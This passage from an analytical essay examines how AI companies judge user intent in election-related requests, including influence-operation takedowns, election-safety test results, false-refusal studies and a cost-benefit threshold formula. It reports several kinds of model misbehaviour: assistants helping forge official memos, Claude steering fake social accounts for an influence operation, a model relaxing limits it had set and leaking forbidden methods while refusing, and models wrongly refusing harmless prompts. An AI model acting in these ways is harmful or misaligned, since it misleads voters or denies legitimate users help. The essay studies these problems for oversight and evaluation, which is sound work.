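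The Brennan Center's tests show the risk of relying on marks, including the "SAMPLE" stamp on a forged notice. The fictional mark on the Homeland Security memo protected nobody as long as another version of the same product would leave it off. Ahmed also describes tools that produced almost everything the researchers asked for but left out one incriminating detail, which was easy to put back. He suggests that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. An invented county is harder to remove than a stamp because its name can appear in every line, on the seal and in the web address. But even that can be edited, so the assistant should consider how much work someone would still have to do to make a usable fake. They would have to do nearly all of it if the assistant wrote only an exercise timeline, but almost none if it wrote a memo that was perfect except for one word.

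Invisible marks don't solve this yet. A California law that took effect in August 2026 requires companies to attach information about origin to the images their tools generate. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots still weren't checking for it in October. If a voter asked one of them about a training picture that had spread outside the training, it might say the picture was real.

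### Verifying who is asking

A company can also verify who someone is before they make a request. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity, where the same information can help someone repair a system or break into it. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified individuals access to advanced models for defensive work. OpenAI has offered free special access to state election authorities and to voting-system makers registered with the US Election Assistance Commission. It says it is also working with companies that provide election services.

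These programmes are for finding and fixing weaknesses in software, and OpenAI hasn't said that they allow anyone to make deepfakes. A similar programme could cover election training. A state office could register, name the staff who run its exercises and confirm that the officials it imitates have agreed. The company could keep a record of what it made and ask the office to account for anything that leaked. This would give the company much better evidence that a request was for training than a user's unsupported claim in a chat.

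Verifying who someone is doesn't establish what they plan to do. Kramer was a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, so a programme that admitted experienced election professionals might have admitted him. Such a programme would have to approve particular uses as well as people, and it should not approve a live call to voters.

Another objection is that verification favours established institutions. A voting-machine manufacturer has a federal registration to show, but a student, a freelance reporter or a volunteer group in a small town may have nothing comparable. Even a county clerk is not a state election authority. The people left out may be the ones who notice problems that larger organisations miss, such as false notices in a language few researchers speak. The company also has a conflict of interest if it decides who may examine its products, because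 it could turn away its harshest critics without having to say why.

The objection is strong against making verified access the only route for research, but weaker against requiring it for finished fakes of real officials, which few people need. A university, a library association or a state office could vouch for smaller groups so that the company wouldn't have to judge each one. Testers would also still need to be able to use ordinary accounts, because verified researchers can't learn how the public version behaves by testing a more permissive one.

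### Protecting testers from punishment

The company's monitoring systems may also mistake a tester with an ordinary account for an attacker. She could lose the account, or fear a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that these risks discourage independent research. They proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers who follow rules for disclosing what they find. They also wanted testers protected from losing their accounts. Independent bodies such as universities would help decide who qualifies, partly so that companies couldn't favour researchers they liked.

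Computer security offers a precedent. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harming the public and use what they learn mainly to make systems safer. The department added that calling something research does not excuse bad faith. The policy doesn't bind companies or state prosecutors, and because the department wrote it for software flaws, it is less clear how it would apply to someone who gets a chatbot to draw a fake memo.

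A similar rule for AI would probably not have protected Kramer, even if he was sincere, because he tested his recording on voters. It could protect the Brennan Center's researchers, who tried their fakes on chatbots.

Such protection doesn't require an assistant to grant the tester's request. When she asks for the memo, the assistant has only her word for what she intends, so it can refuse while the company leaves her account alone. The company can judge her good faith later, when she may be able to show a written plan for the study, a report to the company about what she found, and proof that she kept the fakes off social media.

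## Covert influence campaigns and evidence across many requests

A company that reviews an account afterwards has more evidence than the assistant had when it answered. That evidence matters most in influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion through fake identities, fabricated content or hidden sponsorship. Much of the work is ordinary writing and editing, so an assistant that sees one request at a time may notice nothing odd. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two such operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

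### A Russian research centre in Latin America

The first group of accounts came from Russia. Its operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They worked partly through the Social Research Center, whose supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators used Clark's name to hire, pay and direct local researchers. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

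The operators mostly asked ChatGPT to write reports for their unnamed superiors. They also had it translate and edit, and sometimes produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two of the operation's fake recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to say that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

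The scheme with the widest reach began in Peru. The operators told their superiors that they had posed as Lima's regional education authority and emailed schools, asking them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian news story confirming that one school held such an event. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who say they support Bandera from entering the country.

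OpenAI rated the operation 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and describes how far a campaign spreads into public discussion. OpenAI had never before disrupted a campaign at that level. The rating doesn't show that anyone in Peru or Poland changed their mind about Ukraine.

Several kinds of evidence tied the accounts to the centre. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian. They hid their location with VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. Their reports covered wage scales, hiring and firing, so OpenAI concluded that they probably ran the centre and were not just employees or observers. Investigators also found press stories that matched the Peruvian scheme.

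However, the operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Even so, the false claims suggest what the operators' superiors wanted.

It is unclear who those superiors were. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for stunts that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both.

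### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails pitching them to editors. They signed the articles with the names of seven invented journalists. They also generated internal reports and batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake personas, according to an NBC count that NPR cites. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site. Anyone can publish there without prior review,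 so those posts don't show that an editor was fooled. OpenAI rated the articles 4 on the Breakout Scale. It rated the comments 2, and few people noticed them.

The operators prompted mainly in Persian, and their accounts appeared to originate in Iran. One of their journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", called himself an American freelance writer. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that X's data showed his account connecting through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram's data placed him in Iran.

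OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a commercial firm working for hire, but could not identify one. OpenAI (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about a Russian operation whose accounts produced both propaganda and adverts for unlicensed online gambling. Even if the Iranians worked for money, their purpose was to make readers believe that seven independent Western journalists had written the articles.

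### From one article to a campaign

Suppose a user pastes in an article arguing that the United States should end the war with Iran and asks an assistant to make the English more natural. The user might be an exile, a student, a retired diplomat or a propagandist. The assistant can infer almost nothing about which from the request, even if it is written in Persian. The assistant should edit the article and point out any factual errors.

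He then asks for a short biography of its author, an American freelance writer called Paul Denning. This request could be legitimate, since some people use a pen name to protect relatives in Tehran, and a novelist might want a fictional journalist. But if the user says he is in Iran and will send the biography to editors, the assistant should decline to invent an American identity for him. It could suggest "an Iranian writer using a pseudonym", which protects him without misleading the editors.

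Next he wants biographies for six more journalists, each with a different home town and career. A ghostwriter may have seven clients, but he wouldn't need to invent their biographies. A frightened exile needs only one pseudonym. These explanations become less plausible if investigators find three other accounts drafting articles for the same seven people, and find that the articles have been published. If one account then prepares a report telling a client how many articles "our journalists" have placed, there is little doubt that the group intends to pass off articles from a common source as the work of independent journalists.

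Investigators have to avoid counting the same fact several times. Persian prompts, a VPN and an Instagram account in Iran are all common among people who live in Iran and use ChatGPT. Together they help show where someone is, but they hardly distinguish a propagandist in Tehran from a student there. Even if propagandists showed each sign ten times as often as other users, it would be a serious mistake to multiply the three and raise the odds that a user is a propagandist a thousandfold. The invented biographies are better evidence because a student would not need seven of them.

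### The comparison with conspiracy

Prosecutors often have to ask a jury to infer an agreement from conduct. Douglass Mackey's case showed that similar conduct is not enough when people could have copied a common source. Four strangers might all write articles against the war because they had read the same news, but they would be unlikely to invent the same seven journalists by chance.

A company doesn't have to prove an agreement, though. One person posing as seven journalists deceives readers just as much as a team does, without having to agree with anyone. Links between accounts help a company to show that supposedly independent writers are not independent, whereas links between people in a conspiracy case help to show that they agreed. Agreement by itself isn't a sign of deception either, since forty volunteers may agree to post about a candidate on the same evening.

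People can also take part in an operation without knowing it. Suppose an employee of the Social Research Center in Lima had used her own account to edit an interview about Indian migrants. Investigators could have linked her to Mia Clark through her employer, her subject and the published article. But she would not have intended to deceive readers or known that she was helping someone else do so. A prosecutor would need evidence of what she knew before charging her as a conspirator, and a company should look for similar evidence before banning her. The company could close the accounts used to run the centre and leave hers open.

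### When one request reveals the plan

An assistant does not always need a long pattern of requests to infer intent. The Russian operators' reports to their superiors revealed more than any number of edited articles would have. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

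Some operators of covert influence campaigns have revealed their methods by asking ChatGPT to help with internal paperwork. KPBS (2025) describes a China-linked operation whose operators had ChatGPT write a performance review explaining how they had set up and run the campaign. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), another group, which invented American and Chinese immigrant personas, asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed its security precautions.

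Such a document still needs checking, because a journalist might ask an assistant to translate or edit a leaked report. In the performance review case, OpenAI compared the document with what the accounts were doing on social media and found a close match. A journalist's leaked copy might match the operation too, but she would not be using her account to produce the operation's posts.

In 2025, Anthropic found that a group selling political influence to clients had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that Claude also made tactical decisions about how the accounts engaged with other people. A request to make such decisions has far fewer innocent explanations than a request to edit an article, although a researcher might ask for something similar in a closed simulation.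 The messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm that a state was involved. A company can therefore be fairly sure that an operation is deceptive without knowing who is paying for it.

### Who should decide what

The assistant should judge the conversation it can see. It can edit an opinion article and refuse to write a school notice in the name of an education authority that didn't issue it. It should not treat every article critical of Ukraine or the United States as possible propaganda. That would deny help to many sincere writers. Campaign operators could also still have their own staff write the articles, as the Social Research Center mostly did.

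An intent classifier, an automated system that labels requests or accounts as probably harmful or legitimate, can search for patterns that don't appear in any single conversation. It might flag four accounts that keep using the same seven bylines. That should prompt a closer look, but the classifier can't determine whether the bylines belong to real clients. Anthropic divides the work in roughly this way. Its classifiers detect possible violations, and its threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. OpenAI also has teams that look for patterns of misuse and investigate covert operations.

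Investigators can also check evidence that never passed through the assistant. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) began as an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they examined on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT had not produced any of the site's articles, so refusing requests could not have kept them off the site. The operators had also told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. Someone who fears prejudice might ask for that too, but the request looked more suspicious alongside the copied articles.

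### Help given before anyone notices

A company that waits for a pattern before it acts will help with the early requests that form the pattern. The Iranian operation's articles appeared over about fifteen months, and banning the accounts didn't remove the articles. The Daily Kos posts were still online when NPR reported on the operation, although Middle East Monitor had taken down its pages for the fake authors.

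The assistant probably gave the Iranians more uplift, or help beyond what they could do without it, than it gave the Russians. Linvill thought AI had helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years earlier. The Russians were already paying researchers to write for them. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier.

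Earlier detection would reduce this help without turning away honest writers, and AI companies are better placed than social media companies to detect campaigns early. In a statement quoted by WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic said that a social network can detect an operation once its posts are circulating, but "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built."

Bans don't always keep people out. OpenAI (2025) found that people from a likely Iranian operation it had banned the previous August had come back. They asked in Persian for batches of about a dozen short comments in English and Spanish, which accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted on X. Assistants also still sometimes go along with simulated influence campaigns in Anthropic's tests.

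### Privacy and outside review

To detect an influence operation before it publishes anything, a company has to examine material that people haven't chosen to make public. To connect accounts, it has to compare users' conversations or information derived from them. This monitoring can also discourage users from discussing politics with an assistant, which many do more openly than they would under their own name online. OpenAI says it monitors "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes", but its election statement doesn't describe either.

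A company can limit the intrusion by first having software look for repeated bylines or identical instructions, and letting people read conversations only for a specific reason. It should be especially careful about giving information to governments. OpenAI shared information on the Russian and Iranian cases with what it called the relevant authorities. Sharing is reasonable when someone has impersonated an education office, but mistakenly reporting a dissident could put them in far more danger than closing their account would.

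Outsiders can check only part of what the companies find. Reporters found the fake journalists' articles and the Peruvian story, but they couldn't examine the prompts or the technical links between accounts. The Burke Institute has disputed *Le Monde*'s reporting on OpenAI's findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* points out that the institute's unsigned statement didn't address UNICEF's denial of the partnership claimed on the institute's website. The copied articles also count heavily against the institute. But OpenAI acknowledged that a few real people in Israel may have represented it. OpenAI said it couldn't determine how they were related to the operators in Russia, and outside readers can't either.

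The published cases are also selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its examples as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Even if all of them are correct, they may reveal little about how accurate routine bans are. A critic quoted by WDBO objected that AI companies make value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

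### Exiles, ghostwriters and volunteers

Some honest groups look much like influence operations. A dozen Iranian exiles in Toronto might share an account, write in Persian, ask for English articles and publish them under pseudonyms in the same week. The Russians made this problem worse by presenting their front as a centre for diaspora research, because real centres of that kind may now attract suspicion. Investigators should look for invented credentials or a concealed sponsor, and not treat a foreign language or an unpopular view of a war as evidence of either.

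A ghostwriter may write articles in the voices of seven clients and pitch all of them to editors. This would look suspicious to a classifier, but her clients are real people who know what she has written and accept responsibility for it. She could show a contract or have a client confirm the arrangement. If a single company paid for all seven articles and told her to hide that, readers would be misled about the sponsor even though the seven people are real.

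Forty volunteers for Dana Reyes might each paste the same campaign message into an assistant, ask for a more personal version, and post the similar results on the same evening. If they post under their own names because they support Reyes, their coordination doesn't deceive anyone about how many supporters she has. The same posts would mislead people about her support if two people ran all forty accounts. OpenAI might still prohibit the volunteers' messages as scaled campaigning, but it shouldn't describe them as a covert operation.

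### Appeals and mistaken bans

OpenAI and Google let users appeal, but an appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know what she is accused of. A company could tell the ghostwriter which seven names caused concern without explaining how it connected the accounts. She could then respond to the concern, while a propagandist given the same kind of notice would learn less about how to avoid detection. In doubtful cases, the company could ask the user for an explanation before banning the account, and limit only the disputed work while it waited.

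OpenAI's and Anthropic's election statements give little idea of how well appeals work, because neither gives the number of people who appealed against a ban or got their account back. OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute refers to "a cluster" of banned accounts without giving the number or mentioning whether any of the users objected.

Figures on successful appeals would help, but operatives can appeal dishonestly and honest users may give up. A better check would be to let independent reviewers, bound to secrecy, examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. They could see the prompts and the links between accounts that a company has good reason not to publish, and could ask the Toronto exiles for their side.

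## How often judgements of intent are wrong

Even a reviewer who reads every prompt behind a ban may not learn what the user intended, so nobody can simply count the mistakes in real conversations. Researchers instead write their own requests and decide beforehand which ones an assistant should grant. They can then count false refusals, where the assistant declines a legitimate request, and missed misuse, where it helps someone who means to do harm.

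### Anthropic's election tests

In April 2026, Anthropic reported how two of its models had handled 600 election prompts based on how people talk to Claude. Half were harmful, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one.

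A perfect score on 300 harmful prompts doesn't show that a model never fails. A model that failed on 1% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row correctly (0.99^300), so the score is just about compatible with a 1% error rate. The same is true of the perfect score on the 300 legitimate prompts. At that error rate, a model that received a million legitimate requests would wrongly refuse 10,000 of them.

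That calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble a random sample of real requests, which they probably don't. Somebody first had to sort them into harmful and legitimate, and a request that could be either fits neither category. The request for a picture of the closed polling place would be hard to sort, since the teacher and the saboteur type the same words. The test shows that the models recognise clear cases, which is a necessary but easier part of judging intent.

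Later results come from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish on a new model's tests. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 added a test of longer election conversations, with twelve scenarios each run ten times. In each scenario, a simulated user starts with mild requests and gradually escalates. One user wants code to help clone an elected official's voice, and another wants invented election claims packaged to go viral. The table shows results without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the models in its own app. The last row comes from Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

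| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Legitimate prompts refused | Long conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 0.33% | 90% (± 4) |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 91% (± 4) |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 0% | 93% (± 5) |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% (± 4) |
| Mythos 5.1 | 99.67% | 0% | 90% (± 5) |

The differences between these models are too small to rank them. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.33% on the harmful prompts in the July card and 100% in the September card, a change of two prompts. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports election results slightly below Opus 5's but within the margin of error.

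The gap between single prompts and long conversations is much larger. In April, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of simulated influence operations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5, an earlier model, tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal sooner in a conversation than previous models had.

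Long conversations are a better test of judging intent because the user's aim emerges gradually. But the user in these tests is another Claude model following a persona written by Anthropic's policy experts, and a human saboteur may be more patient and better at lying. All the election scenarios also involve possible violations, so they measure missed misuse but not false refusals, and a model that refused to discuss politics for more than two messages would presumably score very well.

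The scores also depend on what Anthropic considers harmful. One of the twelve scenarios concerns targeting voters by psychological profile. Anthropic dropped its specific ban on such targeting in November, so an answer that failed in July might now be acceptable. In another case, Opus 5 declined to write reactions to a debate in the voices of several fictional people, because the reactions could serve as templates for fake grassroots posts. Anthropic lists this as an improvement over Opus 4.8, but a novelist who wanted the posts for a chapter would call it a false refusal.

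Anthropic also tests whether models can run an influence campaign by themselves, from planning to posting. In April, models with their usual training and safeguards refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. These tests involve almost no judgement of intent, because the aim is explicit in the instructions. In one scenario, the instructions are to use fake grassroots accounts to reduce turnout for a candidate.

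Scores on the voter suppression task suggest how much a model could add to a campaign if it misjudged a user's intent. A version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training scored 23.5 out of 32 in July, and a similar version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 in September. The targets were simulated, so the scores don't show that real voters would have stayed at home.

### False refusals on other subjects

Refusal rates on harmless prompts vary widely between tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 with 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, none of them about elections. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older collection of harmless questions containing alarming words, and between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder collection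 of harmless prompts.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest false-refusal rate on FalseReject but refused only 1.6% of XSTest. A model's score therefore depends heavily on which legitimate requests the testers choose. The same is true within politics. Mythos 5 refused none of Anthropic's 300 legitimate election prompts but 5.1% of the prompts in the company's test of political even-handedness. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because Anthropic did not select these prompts for being harmless.

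In Jordan's screening, a separate classifier stopped Opus 5 from answering 794 prompts, and the model itself refused 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets whose makers had labelled them harmless. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no such blocks. Both kinds of refusal look like a failure to help to the user, so a test of the model alone can miss about half of them.

Companies sometimes choose to accept more false alarms. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce their false alarms. A county technician asking about a flaw in voting software could trigger one of these classifiers, even though they aren't meant for election requests.

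Refusals are also hard to count. A search for stock refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% across all the prompts, while Jordan's judges, two models from other companies, put it at 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opened with such a phrase and then answered.

Stock phrases in training examples may also cause false refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small open models on examples of refusals. When each example opened with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless questions. When the examples gave the reason without the phrase, it answered 71%. Removing the phrase left the model's compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test set and raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

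Kim and Kim's explanation is that the formula teaches a model to associate refusal with surface wording. One of their models refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. A campaign worker who wants to "attack" a rival's record or "target" older voters uses similarly alarming words for ordinary work. But Kim and Kim's models were small and had little safety training, and the large commercial ones evidently do much better on XSTest.

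### People confuse mental states too

The people who label test prompts and review accounts also make mistakes. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues tested whether ordinary Americans could apply the Model Penal Code's four categories. Participants read short stories about a man who harms someone, in versions that differed only in his state of mind. They could regularly tell purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct apart, even without the Code's definitions, but could not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct.

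Matthew Ginther and colleagues' *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) later reached a more favourable result. It asked participants to judge what someone knew about a fact, such as whether his briefcase contained drugs. With little or no training, they sorted the cases largely as the Code assumes. But they tended to regard recklessness as enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge.

Each story in the 2011 experiments described what John was thinking, but the participants still had difficulty applying the categories. A reviewer has the same difficulty and must also guess what the user was thinking. If a company banned users who knew that a polling date was false but only warned those who suspected it was, two reviewers could easily punish the same user differently.

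Participants recognised purpose more easily, which gives some support to rules that depend on it. But John had no opportunity to lie to them about his plans.

### Why most flags can be wrong

An intent classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests for campaign material and 1,000 come from people who plan to do harm, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose the classifier is right 99% of the time on both harmful and legitimate requests.

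Suppose an AI assistant judges intent correctly for 99% of both harmful and legitimate requests, and that 1,000 out of a million election-related requests are harmful. It would flag 990 of the harmful requests, but also 9,990 of the legitimate ones. Only about 9% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

The flags are still useful to investigators, because a flagged request is about ninety times as likely to be harmful as an average one.

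The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. If 1% of requests were harmful, half the flags would be correct. If 10% were, about 92% of the flags would be correct. Requests for a forged notice from the county clerk are probably harmful much more often than requests for campaign texts, so the same classifier's flags would be correct more often there. Anthropic's midterm figures suggested that perhaps one election conversation in 250 contained a violation, and at that rate about 28% of the flags would be correct.

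Catching all 1,000 saboteurs would add only ten correct flags, which would hardly improve the share of flags that are right. Wrongly flagging one legitimate request in 1,000, instead of one in 100, would cut false alarms from 9,990 to 999, and half the flags would then be right. When misuse is rare, a company should therefore work hardest on recognising honest requests.

A second check can help, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In that case, another classifier that is also right 99% of the time would confirm about 980 of the flagged harmful requests and only about 100 of the flagged legitimate ones. But a volunteer's odd phrasing could easily mislead both classifiers, just as a Persian prompt and an Iranian address can both make the same honest student look suspicious.

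A company might also have the model flag uncertain cases and pass them to a person. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests covered subjects such as weapons, fraud and manipulation, not elections specifically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time overall, but only 78% to 79% on requests that it usually answered but sometimes refused, or the reverse.

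Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its own responses were right 98.3% of the time when it gave its highest confidence, which it did for 85% of the requests. GPT-5.2's confidence would be harder to rely on, since 80% of its wrong predictions came with the highest confidence. Even a model that predicted its own responses perfectly could misjudge intent, for example by correctly predicting that it would refuse an honest satirist.

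The models also wavered on different requests from the ones Gondil expected. They almost always answered the requests Gondil labelled "borderline", and made most of their wrong predictions on those labelled "likely harmful". A company that looks for doubtful cases only among the requests its own staff find ambiguous might therefore miss many of them.

### When the risk justifies refusing

Whether a 9% chance of misuse is enough to refuse depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the user will misuse the help, *B* its value to a legitimate user, and *H* the harm a misuser could do. Uplift, *u*, is the fraction of that harm that depends on the assistant's help. It is 0 if the misuser could do all of the harm without the assistant, and 1 if they could do none of it.

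Helping brings an average benefit of (1 − *p*)*B* and an average harm of *puH*. Refusing brings neither. The assistant should therefore refuse when *puH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *uH*) > *B*, so the assistant should refuse when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *uH*)

If the help is worth 1 to an honest user and the harm is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, when the assistant contributes all of the harm. If it contributes only a tenth, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. The flagged request's 9% chance of misuse is between these two thresholds. The assistant should therefore help if a forger could do nine-tenths of the work himself. It should refuse if it would be doing all of his work, even though ten of every eleven people it turned away would be honest.

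| Harm, if the help is worth 1 | Uplift 1 | Uplift 0.1 | Uplift 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 50 | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |

The figures for harm are invented, and no experiment can establish how many evenings of a volunteer's work equal one lost vote. But a company makes such a comparison even if it never writes the figures down. If it refuses a request when only 0.2% of the people who make it are dishonest, it is acting as though the harm it could add by helping a dishonest person were about 500 times the benefit of helping an honest one. Writing the figures down would at least let critics dispute them. The formula also puts a number on a judgement that Claude's many-senders exercise leaves to the model.

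Low uplift favours helping only when honest users gain relatively more from the help than malicious users do. A county website that publishes the absentee ballot rules reduces the uplift to a forger, but an honest voter can read it too. If it reduced the value of the assistant's help to both by the same proportion, the threshold would stay at 2%. The voter probably does gain relatively more here, because a forger will take the trouble to look up the rules, while a busy voter may give up and miss the deadline.

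In estimating its uplift, a company would do better to ask what the user could do if other assistants followed the same rule than to assume he can go to a competitor. If every company made that assumption, each could argue that its uplift is always small and help the forger on the grounds that the others would. Without any assistant's help, the forger would still have free software, public websites and his own typing, which are enough to change "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" but perhaps not to produce a natural translation of a notice for every precinct.

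The calculation so far counts only deliberate misuse, but honest users can also cause harm. Suppose 3% of the unlabelled pictures of closed polling places made for honest users later circulate, and each causes the full harm of 50. The average harm per picture is then 1.5, which exceeds the benefit of 1, so the assistant should refuse even if it is certain the user is honest. The same reasoning supports judging a picture by how it would look to a stranger.

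### How partial help changes the sum

The assistant can often give partial help, but the threshold applies only to a choice between full help and none. Suppose a "classroom example" label leaves the teacher with 90% of the benefit and cuts the picture's usefulness to the saboteur from 1 to 0.05. With the same benefit of 1 and harm of 50, the labelled picture is better than the plain one if the chance of misuse is above about 0.2%, and better than a refusal if that chance is below about 26%.

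Without the option of a label, the assistant would have to know whether the risk was above or below 2%. With that option, adding the label is best at any risk from 0.2% to 26%, so even quite a bad estimate of intent can still lead to the right decision. For a deadpan satirist, the label might leave only 20% of the value. Adding it is then best only between about 1.7% and 7%, so misjudging his intent matters much more.

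Anthropic's September card includes a good example of partial help. A user asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel that included a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model helped with the scene but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel. The omission made the scene less realistic, but it also meant that someone who had invented the novel as a pretext would not get a usable script.

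Partial help can also give away more than the assistant intends. Another user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of campaign supporters with made-up identities. The model kept refusing, but its refusals described how to construct such a list, which might have saved the user some work. Anthropic's newest test of influence operations therefore counts partial assistance towards a harmful outcome as a failure.

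That is a sensible way to catch leaks, but a strict grader could discourage useful compromises. Almost any help with a social media campaign is partial assistance if the user later adds fake accounts. In one of the same company's tests, Mythos 5.1 wrote the legitimate messages but declined to plan the posting schedule and the false account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. The messages were useful to an honest campaign and added little to a dishonest one, which could have written its own. A grader should mark down the help that a deceiver specifically needs.

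### Who bears the errors

The formula adds up benefits and harms as if they all fell on the same person. But a volunteer who gets a false refusal can rephrase her request, while a voter misled by a forged notice may never have used an assistant or agreed to its rules. This is a reason to give the voter's loss more weight than the volunteer's convenience.

These errors affect the company differently. It may hear little from ten thousand mildly annoyed volunteers, while one forged notice traced to its product could bring weeks of bad publicity and a lawsuit. This gives it a reason to refuse too much near an election. At quieter times, paying customers who dislike refusals may push it to refuse too little. Both pressures are largely unrelated to how many voters are at risk.

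False refusals can also affect some groups more than others. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate requests, or 9,990 in total. Suppose one legitimate request in twenty comes from someone who writes awkward English, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of those. If it flagged only about 0.5% of the rest, the total would still be 9,990. Half the false alarms would then fall on a twentieth of the legitimate requests, and the classifier would still be 99% accurate on legitimate requests overall. Anthropic runs its general test of harmless requests in seven languages. A combined refusal rate could be close to zero even if speakers of one language received most of the refusals, so companies should publish the results for each group.

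A mistake also does more harm when the penalty is heavier. Suppose banning an honest user would do 100 units of harm, and banning a real saboteur would prevent 50. By the same reasoning, the company should ban the account only if the chance of misuse exceeds 100/150, or about 67%. A flag that is right 9% of the time could justify declining to make one forged notice, but it is far too unreliable to justify a ban.

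### Swapping the party

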